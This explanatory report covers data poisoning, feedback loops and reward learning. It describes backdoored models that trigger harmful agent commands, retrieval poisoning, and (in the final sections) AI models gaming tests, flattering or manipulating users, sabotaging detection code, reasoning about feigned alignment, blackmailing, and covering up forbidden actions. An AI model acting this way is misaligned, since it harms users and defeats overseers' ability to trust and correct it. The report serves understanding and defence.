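Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds of planted claims kept their meaning. The attack that needs only 250 documents may therefore fail against a developer who rewrites most of the training text. Hu and colleagues' prose documents are more like the planted claims because they state a false fact, but nobody has reported testing them against such a rewrite.

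Buying adverts would be a simpler way to place text on many pages, but it doesn't work because a typical crawler (the program that copies web pages for later use) saves the page before the advert has loaded. Graf and colleagues cite earlier researchers who showed that an attacker could edit Wikipedia or buy lapsed web addresses that published datasets still listed. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one modern training collection, Dolma 3, so comments could reach more of the data. Graf and colleagues ran all these tests on saved pages and private copies of websites, to avoid harming real ones, and they used only Dolma 3's filters. A company that used stricter filters or removed comments would let through much less of an attacker's text.

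### Shared datasets and ready-made models

An attacker can avoid the filters by publishing a finished dataset or checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model), because many developers start from one that someone else has put online. In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run malicious commands.

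The number of poisoned examples seems to matter in fine-tuning as it does in pretraining. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an open chatbot with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples in which it complied when a trigger was present. How reliably the trigger worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. Developers therefore can't count on making a suspect dataset safe by adding clean examples.

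For checkpoints, the number of poisoned examples hardly matters, because the attacker controls all the training. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained two open models to issue a harmful command when a trigger appeared anywhere in the text the agent was reading, such as a file it opened during a routine task. The attack worked up to 96.2% of the time. Planting the backdoor made the models worse at programming, but further training on clean tasks restored most or all of the lost ability and left the backdoor in place. Some of the backdoored models did better on standard tests than clean versions, which would give people a reason to download them.

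Planting a backdoor may not require retraining the model. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a method that does it by making small changes directly to the model's parameters. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons is enough, and that advanced AI agents can spot the edits.

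In each of these demonstrations, researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so the results show that such attacks are possible but don't measure how often they happen. For a real attack to work, the victim must also choose the attacker's model from the many available. But a buyer has little means of checking whether a model is safe. Syros and colleagues note that people cannot read a model's parameters as they would read source code, and that there is no established procedure for certifying a downloaded model as free of backdoors.

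### Poisoned search results

Reports of "poisoned" chatbots in everyday use often involve false web pages retrieved by a search tool rather than poisoned training data. In retrieval, a chatbot fetches pages when a user asks a question, and the model processes them before answering. A false page can change the answer as soon as the search tool finds it, without changing the model's parameters. The effect ends when the page disappears or the tool stops choosing it. Poisoned training data has no effect until a developer trains and releases a new model, and deleting the original page afterwards does not remove the effect.

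This difference makes timing useful evidence. In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users an AI summary stating that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. The story was a hoax from a Reddit community that tries to feed nonsense to AI systems. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) calls the community r/poison and reports that it has 46,000 followers, though Reddit's spokesperson called it r/poisonai. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) reported the false answer on 25 June, 18 days after the supposed death.

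DuckDuckGo's AI tool uses models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. It is very unlikely that any of these companies collected the posts, trained a new model on them and released it within 18 days, so the hoax almost certainly entered through live retrieval. The posts and the answer gave the same date and the same absurd cause of death, which is strong evidence that the hoax changed the answer, but there is no evidence that it changed a model. Dellinger also partly blames the AI, which combined its sources badly.

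AdNews reports that the answer has since been corrected, and quotes Robbie Ford, a Monash University researcher, calling such attacks "pretty effective". One success isn't enough to show that, since nobody has counted the community's failures. Reddit has left the community alone because it considers the posts clearly satire. Readers of the posts would see the joke at once, but the summary repeated the claim with no sign that it was a joke.

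Companies use the same weakness to sell things. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reported that peptide sellers had been spamming a Reddit community for "biohackers" to influence the answers of ChatGPT and Google. Reddit is an attractive target because it is one of the sources chatbots cite most often, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). Ford told AdNews that the hoaxers are doing something functionally similar to brands that try to improve their standing in AI answers.

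The target here is again live search. The reporting is good evidence that sellers are trying to change its answers, but weaker evidence of how many they have changed. Success is plausible, because research described by Antipov (2026) in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* found that short comments from other users could mislead AI search and that the systems gave more weight to ordinary users' text than to vetted sources. Reddit told AdNews that its newer defences block 23 million views of spam a day and have cut users' exposure to spam by 20%. These company figures measure what people see on Reddit, which may differ from what a search tool retrieves.

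### The Pravda network

The best-known case, which is more serious and harder to interpret, is the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of websites that spreads pro-Kremlin claims. In early 2025, NewsGuard, which monitors misinformation, said the network was deliberately filling the web with these claims so that language models would repeat them, a tactic now called "LLM grooming". NewsGuard's audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time, according to *Ruská dezinformační síť „Pravda“ otravuje západní modely umělé inteligence*, a post on a Czech blog (Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka, 2026).

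Other groups have since looked at Russian influence on chatbots more broadly. The British think tank Demos studied claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outfit under EU sanctions, as InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) asked about subjects that mainstream news outlets hardly cover. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, a study from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, collected answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The results look contradictory at first:

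| Audit | Answers | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Demos | 3,000 from five models | About one in six supported or amplified the false claims, and 52% rebutted them |
| Global Disinformation Index | 128 from each of two models | 70% and 71% repeated contested or false claims |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 from four assistants | 34.6% of Russian answers cited hostile-state sources, compared with 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian ones |

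Much of the variation comes from what the auditors asked and what they counted. The Global Disinformation Index chose subjects on which propaganda had little competition, so its 70% doesn't describe the answers that people usually get. Collecting a large number of answers doesn't correct for unrepresentative questions. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues counted citations, but an assistant can cite a propaganda site in order to contradict it.

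Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, argue that earlier audits overstated the problem, mainly because they tested a few models on a small number of questions. Their own study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026, used an automated system to run larger audits. They found that leading chatbots were much less likely to repeat or cite Kremlin propaganda than previous work suggested, even when asked about stories the Kremlin was promoting, and especially when asked general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. These findings are reassuring for typical questions, but they don't rule out high rates of propaganda on obscure subjects or in languages with fewer reliable sources.

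There is a separate dispute about whether the network has changed the models themselves. The Global Disinformation Index attributes its results to "data voids", subjects on which a model's search finds little except the propaganda. It found that both models it tested sometimes repeated the claims "in their own voice", without context or rebuttal. Demos describes a similar tactic, in which propagandists place false stories on respectable-looking sites for search tools to find.

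The Latvian study supports this explanation. The assistants cited hostile-state sources almost nine times as often in Russian as in Latvian, as would be expected if they search for pages in the user's language. The rate did not rise before the election, though it might have if someone had been flooding the web to influence the vote. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the way the assistants retrieve pages.

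None of this proves that the models' parameters are unaffected. Developers have probably collected some of the network's pages along with the rest of the web. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents is a poor guide to what those pages could do, because a false claim about a well-known battle is outnumbered by thousands of accurate reports. But a subject with almost no search results is probably almost absent from the training data too, so a modest number of false pages about it might be enough to influence a model.

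An auditor could learn more by asking the same model the same questions with web search switched off. Any false claims that remained would come from the model's parameters, though they might be mistakes that the propaganda didn't cause. The published rates don't separate false claims found through web search from those produced by the parameters. At present, there is good evidence that pro-Kremlin sites influence some live answers, but only weak evidence that the Pravda network has changed a model through its training data.

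A case from Armenia shows how hard it can be to trace a chatbot's answer to its source. In March 2026, fake videos appeared in which foreign rock stars criticised the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) describes a test months later in which journalists asked four chatbots, in three languages, whether internationally famous artists had criticised him. The chatbots said yes in 11 of 24 answers. In one, Claude named the singer Serj Tankian as the best example, but the journalists could find no such criticism, and Tankian was not among the stars they had identified in the fakes. Claude may have made this up in response to a leading question. With so few answers and several months between the videos and the test, the case is weak evidence for either route.

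### Sabotage aimed at training data

At least one campaign has openly tried to damage AI training. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, asks website owners to add hidden links that lead AI companies' crawlers to faulty code. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisers want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An insider told The Register that members work for major US AI companies. When Landymore wrote, nobody knew how many sites would take part or whether the companies could easily filter out the code.

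The 250-document result is only limited evidence that the Poison Fountain campaign could work. The campaign aims to make models worse at programming in general, without a trigger, so its faulty code has to compete with all the working code in the training data. Developers also test their models' programming and would probably notice a large drop. The campaign shows that people are willing to attack training data, but there is no public evidence that it has harmed a model.

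A backdoor like Hu and colleagues' would be much harder to notice than faulty code, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has planted one. Outsiders can save a false search answer and trace it to a Reddit post, as they did with DuckDuckGo, but most companies do not publish their models' training text.

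## How can a model's decisions distort the data it learns from?

A lender learns whether an applicant will repay only if it grants the loan. If its model wrongly refuses people with short credit histories, the lender never sees the repayments that would expose the mistake, and the next version of the model learns from records that leave those people out. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs change the data it later learns from, and it can arise without an attacker. Researchers have studied such loops most closely in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol.

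### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a large US vendor of predictive policing software, on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the algorithm's predicted risk of another one nearby. In 2010, West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard, both largely non-white and poor, had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest of the city. A national health survey, matched to Oakland's population, suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. On the 2011 data, the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

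The bias described so far is selection bias in a static dataset. To simulate a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the next day's data. The gap between the predicted crime rates in the targeted areas and elsewhere then kept widening. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows how a loop could develop, but not how quickly it would in a real city.

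### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball represents a recorded crime in district A, and each black ball represents one in district B. Every morning the police draw a ball at random, put it back and send their only officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

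Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either district. The first discovery is equally likely to come from A or B. If it comes from A, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the next discovery has a 2/3 chance of coming from A. If A keeps producing the discoveries, the chance rises to 3/4, then 4/5. The first four discoveries all come from the same district 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% if the officer chose a district by flipping a coin each morning. After four discoveries in the same district, the urn would send the officer there on five days out of six.

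Nothing pulls the urn back towards an even split, because the officer collects hardly any evidence about the other district. In the long run every split is equally likely, from no patrols in A to no patrols in B. A department with more history would see less random movement, but its patrols would stay close to the split in its past records. If it started with 60 recorded crimes in A and 40 in B, A's share of patrols would usually settle between 50% and 70%, even though the two districts have equal crime.

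When the rates differ, the outcome is more extreme. Ensign and colleagues proved that if officers find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the urn will eventually send them only to B. But the shift is very slow. If both districts start with the same number of balls and we ignore chance, B's share is only 56% by the time A's record has grown tenfold. For B to reach 90%, A's record would have to grow about 3.5-billion-fold, which won't happen in any city.

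The feedback loop runs faster when old crime records expire, because each new record then makes up a larger share of the data. Ensign and colleagues tested this in simulations using estimated drug crime in two Oakland districts, where the district with more crime should have received 56.7% of patrols. Each record had a 1% chance of being removed per round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending every patrol to that district.

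Their correction discounts crimes that officers found because the model had sent them there. After a discovery, the police draw a second ball and record the crime only if the colours differ. Suppose they send 900 patrols to district A and 100 to district B and find crime on 10% of visits to each, which gives 90 discoveries in A and 10 in B. The rule keeps about a tenth of those in A and nine-tenths of those in B, so each district adds about nine records. The same filter can be applied to PredPol's input data without changing the software. In simulations, PredPol's predictions then fluctuated around the right ratio, though they remained noisy.

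The correction assumes that officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is. If they search people more aggressively in A than in B, the filter corrects for the number of patrols but not for the difference in searches.

### What victims report

PredPol objected that it did not use arrests or drug offences in its predictions. Much of the data in such systems comes from victims, who can report a burglary whether or not a patrol was nearby. Ensign and colleagues' formula suggests that these reports help a lot. If reports are accurate and count as much as officers' discoveries, the busier Oakland district ends up with about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 56.7%. In their simulations of PredPol itself, however, the system still seemed prone to runaway feedback when many of the records were reports.

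But victims don't report crime equally everywhere. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that both arrests and citizens' reports reflect how well people document crime in each area. The Oakland data also included incidents without an arrest. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because they could check the police records against health surveys.

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá to measure how much unequal reporting could affect predictions. They used a survey in which 13% to 33% of victims, depending on the district, had reported the crime to the police. A model similar to PredPol's, trained only on reported crimes, predicted about a fifth of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén, the district with the most victims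 per head and the lowest reporting rate. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, it predicted 26% too many hot spots.

Dividing the predictions by each district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the truth, but the model still often chose the wrong streets, because a district-wide rate does not show where in the district the unreported crimes took place. Akpinar and colleagues did not simulate patrols changing the data, so they found a bias in the records rather than a feedback loop, and Ensign and colleagues' filter would not remove that bias.

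### Evidence from real patrols

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas, without knowing whether an algorithm or a human analyst had chosen them. The racial mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. There were roughly twice as many arrests inside the target areas when the algorithm chose them, but those areas also had more crime.

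This is good evidence that the algorithm did not immediately make arrests more skewed than the analysts' maps did. It is little evidence about feedback loops, because the trial lasted six to eight months in each division and switched between methods from day to day, so any distortion that built up in the crime records could have affected both. The analysts may also have shared the algorithm's biases. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* adds that an earlier study, which reported favourable results from field trials in Los Angeles and Kent, had several authors with a financial stake in PredPol.

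Patrols can also deter crime, which the urn model leaves out. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, measured this effect in a US jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019 the police changed the list of crimes that PredPol used, which moved the target areas, but the software kept calculating the old ones in the background. Jabri could therefore compare places that appeared on officers' maps with similar places that did not. Being on the map prevented about three serious crimes per 1,000 target areas. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise, but the evidence for that was weaker.

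The loop can therefore reduce or increase patrols on a street. If patrols prevent robberies, the model will predict fewer there and officers will move elsewhere. If patrols produce traffic stops and the model counts them, officers will keep coming back. Arrests can still be unfair when patrols deter crime. Jabri found that patrols widened the gap between Black and White people in arrests for serious violent crime and traffic incidents.

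A feedback loop doesn't always work against the same group. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight sets of conditions. They compared PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. PredPol was the most accurate on average in seven of the eight, and generally the fairest. But under PredPol, patrols became more unequally distributed between neighbourhoods in all eight, compared with six under hot-spot policing based on the past month's crimes. When the data covered all crimes, PredPol mostly shifted patrols towards White neighbourhoods, but with data on aggravated assaults alone, it shifted them towards Black ones.

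Semsar and colleagues also found that the bias sometimes shrank before growing again, because real crime patterns changed during the year. Their simulation left out deterrence and used one reporting rate for the whole city, so it can't predict what would happen in Baltimore. But it gives a city good reason to run such a test on its own data and to include its existing methods in the comparison.

The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) reports persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods PredPol targeted and the rest, based on more than 5.9 million of the software's real-world predictions. A feedback loop could have contributed to this pattern, but so could biased records or real differences in crime.

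### Retraining on the consequences

Google Flu Trends estimated flu outbreaks from people's searches. It overestimated flu from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac report that many people blame Google's own search suggestions, which had begun offering flu-related searches to people who were not ill.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of models whose use changes the outcomes they predict. For instance, a lender may charge a risky-looking borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. The theory also includes, as a special case, applicants who strategically change their features to suit a model.

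Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use. If the developer refits the model each time on the data that its last version produced, the retraining rule is

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θₜ)

A model with parameters θ* is stable if this rule returns the same parameters, which means θ* minimises the average loss on D(θ*).

Suppose a lender predicts a single default rate for a group of borrowers and sets their interest accordingly. Higher interest causes more defaults, so assume the actual default rate is 6% plus 0.4 times the predicted rate. If the lender first predicts 5%, then 8% of the borrowers default. If it uses each observed rate as its next prediction, the default rate rises to 9.2%, then 9.68%, and approaches 10%, where the prediction matches the outcome.

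Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε, the data's sensitivity to the model, is how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The curvature γ measures how steeply the loss must rise as the parameters move away from their best values. The smoothness constant β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or parameters change. When β is large, a small shift in the data can change the retrained model too much. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the lender's case, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2, so the multiplier is 0.4. The gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 2, then 0.8, then 0.32.

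If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. The loss of a large neural network does not have the required curvature, so the theorem does not apply to language models.

Sharp cut-offs can also prevent retraining from settling on a stable model. Imagine that a traffic app predicts a clear road, every driver takes it, and it jams. The app then predicts a jam, every driver avoids the road, and it clears. Retraining makes the app alternate between these predictions forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common when decision-makers act on whether a prediction passes a threshold. Choosing at random among several models can help, because the mixture can be stable even when no single model is. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) presents methods that don't require the data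 to change smoothly and that need exponentially fewer trial deployments than earlier work of this kind.

### Stable but bad

The lender's stable model predicts that 10% of borrowers will default, and 10% do. An audit would find it perfectly calibrated. Yet if the lender had predicted 0% and charged interest to match, only 6% would have defaulted. The 0% prediction is wrong, but even its average squared error is lower, at 0.06 compared with 0.09. (The errors fall because outcomes become more predictable when fewer people default.)

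The lender would not discover this by retraining. If it tried predicting 0%, retraining would raise the prediction to 6%, then 8.4%, and back towards 10%. Data from the stable point do not show what would happen under a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. The lender might still earn more at 10% if the extra interest outweighs the defaults. Squared error does not measure the lender's profits or the harm to borrowers.

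Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model must be close to the one with the lowest error when feedback is weak (ε is small) and the loss is well behaved. When feedback is strong, a company has two ways to lower its error, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. A video site can learn what its users like or steer them towards videos whose appeal is easier to predict.

Accuracy is a poor test of whether a system works well when its predictions influence events. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate predictions are always possible in principle, however strongly they influence events, but are often undesirable.

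Keeping old data can at least help a model reach a stable point. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, showed that models retrained on data from several earlier rounds, not just the latest, do so in a wider range of problems. Old data matter even more when models learn from text that other models wrote.

### Models trained on model-written text

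People post text from language models online, and developers collect it to train new models. If each model learns only from the previous model's output, quality eventually breaks down. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this "model collapse" in 2023 and published their findings in *Nature* in 2024.

Rare items are especially likely to disappear when models learn from the output of earlier models. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words, and a model generates a 1,000-word text to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that the word will not appear. A successor that estimates probabilities by counting words would then give it a probability of zero, and no later model could bring it back. Larger samples slow this loss, but the word's frequency still drifts at random from one generation to the next, much as the mix in the urn does during the early draws.

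The main reply to concerns about model collapse is that developers can keep the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), researchers kept the real data and added each generation's synthetic data to it, and the models did not collapse.

A simple estimate shows why. Say the first model estimates an average from 1,000 real numbers, then generates 1,000 new ones around its estimate. If the second model uses only the new numbers, it inherits the first model's error and adds an independent one of the same typical size, which doubles the expected squared error. If it uses all 2,000, the new random error affects only half the data, so it adds just a quarter as much. The third generation adds a ninth, the fourth a sixteenth, and so on. These are the expected squared errors, with the first model's set to 1:

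| Generation | Only the newest data | All data so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

The values in the last column never exceed π²/6 (about 1.64), the number in the title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024).

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this. It reports that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that bigger models are generally affected more when the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data. Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. *Context Collapse* (2026) notes that researchers have used the term in eight senses. The last column of the table would count as collapse under the strictest sense, which includes any increase in error, but not if collapse means error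 that grows without limit.

The assumptions also differ. The synthetic numbers in the table are noisy, but the process that generates them adds no consistent error of its own. *Strong Model Collapse* allows for synthetic data that differ systematically from real data. This bias does not average out as the dataset grows, and keeping the original data dilutes it but can't remove it.

*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that collapse is not inevitable. When synthetic data are added to older data instead of replacing them, the error stays bounded even as the share of real data falls towards zero. Accumulation is probably the better assumption for judging the worst predictions about the web, since developers can keep their older collections. But rare facts and unusual styles could become much harder to learn long before a model's average performance suffered.

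On the web, unlike in these experiments, people keep writing new text, which should slow any decline. They also choose which machine-written text to post. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* left both effects for later research. If people mostly discard mistakes, their choices would improve the next training set, but if they keep whatever sounds confident or flattering, the next model will learn from more text like that.

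## How does learning from rewards or approval produce unwanted behaviour?

People's approval affects later models by accident when they post the machine-written text they like, but developers can also train a model directly on approval or any other score. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out different behaviours, and a person or a program gives each result a number, called the reward. Training makes the behaviours that received higher rewards more likely.

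The lender's records contained the right answer for every past loan, but a reward is only a score. Training therefore favours anything that raises the score, whether or not the developer intended it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well without doing what the developer wanted the score to measure.

### How a rare cheat takes over

Suppose a developer trains a model to repair faulty programs. The reward is 1 if the repaired program passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. An honest repair works 70% of the time. The model can also make the program recognise the tests and return the expected answers, which always passes but is worthless to users. Or it can report that it could not repair the program, which has a little value because a person can then take over.

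In each round of training, a simple rule multiplies each behaviour's share by e^reward, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%:

| Behaviour | True value | Measured reward | Share at start | After 15 rounds | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt an honest repair | 0.7 | 0.7 | 90% | 50% | 1% |
| Recognise the tests | 0 | 1 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| Report failure | 0.2 | 0 | 9% | 0% | 0% |

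The average reward rises from 0.64 to 0.85 and then to almost 1, while the average true value falls from 0.65 to 0.35 and then to 0.01. A developer who looked only at the reward would think training was going very well.

If the cheat were rarer at the start, it would still overtake honest repair, but later. Starting at 0.01%, it would do so at about round 30 instead of round 15. But if the model never tried the cheat at all, no reward could reinforce it. When a program is beyond repair, cheating overtakes honest attempts sooner, by round 5, because honest attempts earn nothing.

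A reward can also favour something nobody thought about. The Deep Feed's *OpenAI traces goblin quirk in GPT-5 models to personality training feedback loop* (2026) reports that several GPT-5 models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers with creature metaphors higher than equivalent answers without them. The habit then spread into other training data.

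### Approval as the reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation for the model's sycophancy, that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI trains its models using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users can rate an answer as soon as it appears, long before anyone knows whether its advice to quit a job or confront a relative was good.

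In its fuller account, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on these ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests and with the small group of users who tried it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company relied on the test and trial results. The update combined several changes, so the ratings may be only part of the cause.

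In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users who wanted, for example, emotional support or help with a booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of the vulnerable users.

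Adding safety training, or having another model filter out bad answers, helped in some of these settings but made the manipulation subtler in others. The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how often real people would reward manipulation.

### Cheating that spreads

Flattery earned higher ratings in the conversations OpenAI used for training. Rewards can also change a model's behaviour in situations the rewards never covered. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic demonstrated this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model documents about how to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could cheat on.

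The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in unrelated tests. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, it reasoned privately about how to appear to share its developers' aims.

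Nobody had rewarded this behaviour. A likely explanation is that in pretraining text, people who cheat also tend to lie and sabotage, so training that makes a model more like a cheater also makes it more likely to lie and sabotage.

Ordinary safety training on chat conversations partly hid the problem. The model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating. A more surprising remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. This reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model went on cheating in over 99% of cases. This result fits the explanation above, because someone who breaks a rule with permission is not being dishonest.

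Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and instructions that hinted at ways to cheat. They measured misbehaviour with an automated auditor and two staged scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague. Models that had learned to cheat misbehaved more than models that had not. With permission to cheat, they misbehaved about as much as models that had never learned to.

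The remedy may not work on every model. Jose and Stastny report that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit on the models tested.

Permission in the prompt also has to be present throughout training, so Jose and Stastny tried to supply it beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking in interviews and debates, and held to that view when challenged. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs without them. If the documents made no difference, there would be a 1 in 126 chance that the four highest scores all came from the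 runs with them.

The documents caused some misbehaviour before the model learned to cheat, mainly in the blackmail scenario, but the comparison still holds when that scenario is excluded. Documents were more effective at creating a new association, between reward hacking and particular ethical views. Jose and Stastny conclude that overriding an existing association is harder. Their result also gives reason for caution about interviewing a model to find out what it has learned.

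Telling a model during training that it may cheat can also limit the cheating itself. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters entirely on coding answers that involved cheating. With two of the four permissive instructions they tried, the model did better after the training than before it, while unrelated instructions worked much less well. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated almost every time when an added instruction was in the prompt and almost never once the researchers removed it. However, the models could still cheat, and a user's request that happened to resemble the instruction might trigger it.

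### Training that carries over, and training that does not

Good behaviour can spread too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios where an agent can reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone. The model did one of these things 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant turning down similar opportunities reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%, and with about three times as much data it fell to 1%.

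In another dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of transcripts that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated assessment, so it had probably learned more than how to pass one test. The advice had to be of high quality. The misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave and why.

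Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Unlike Jose and Stastny's documents, these still had the intended effect after later reinforcement learning, most likely because that training rewarded harmless behaviour and so supported what the documents taught, whereas Jose and Stastny's rewards worked against their documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack on tasks that encourage it.

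Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models' internal workings, was much less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These cases are consistent with the May results, which came from a limited set of scenarios, but they give reason to doubt that a near-zero rate in those scenarios predicts how a model will behave elsewhere.

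### Prices that no one agreed on

A reward can measure exactly what a system's owner wants and still lead to harm. If two shops each reward a pricing program for profit, the programs may learn to keep prices high at customers' expense, without being told to and without communicating.

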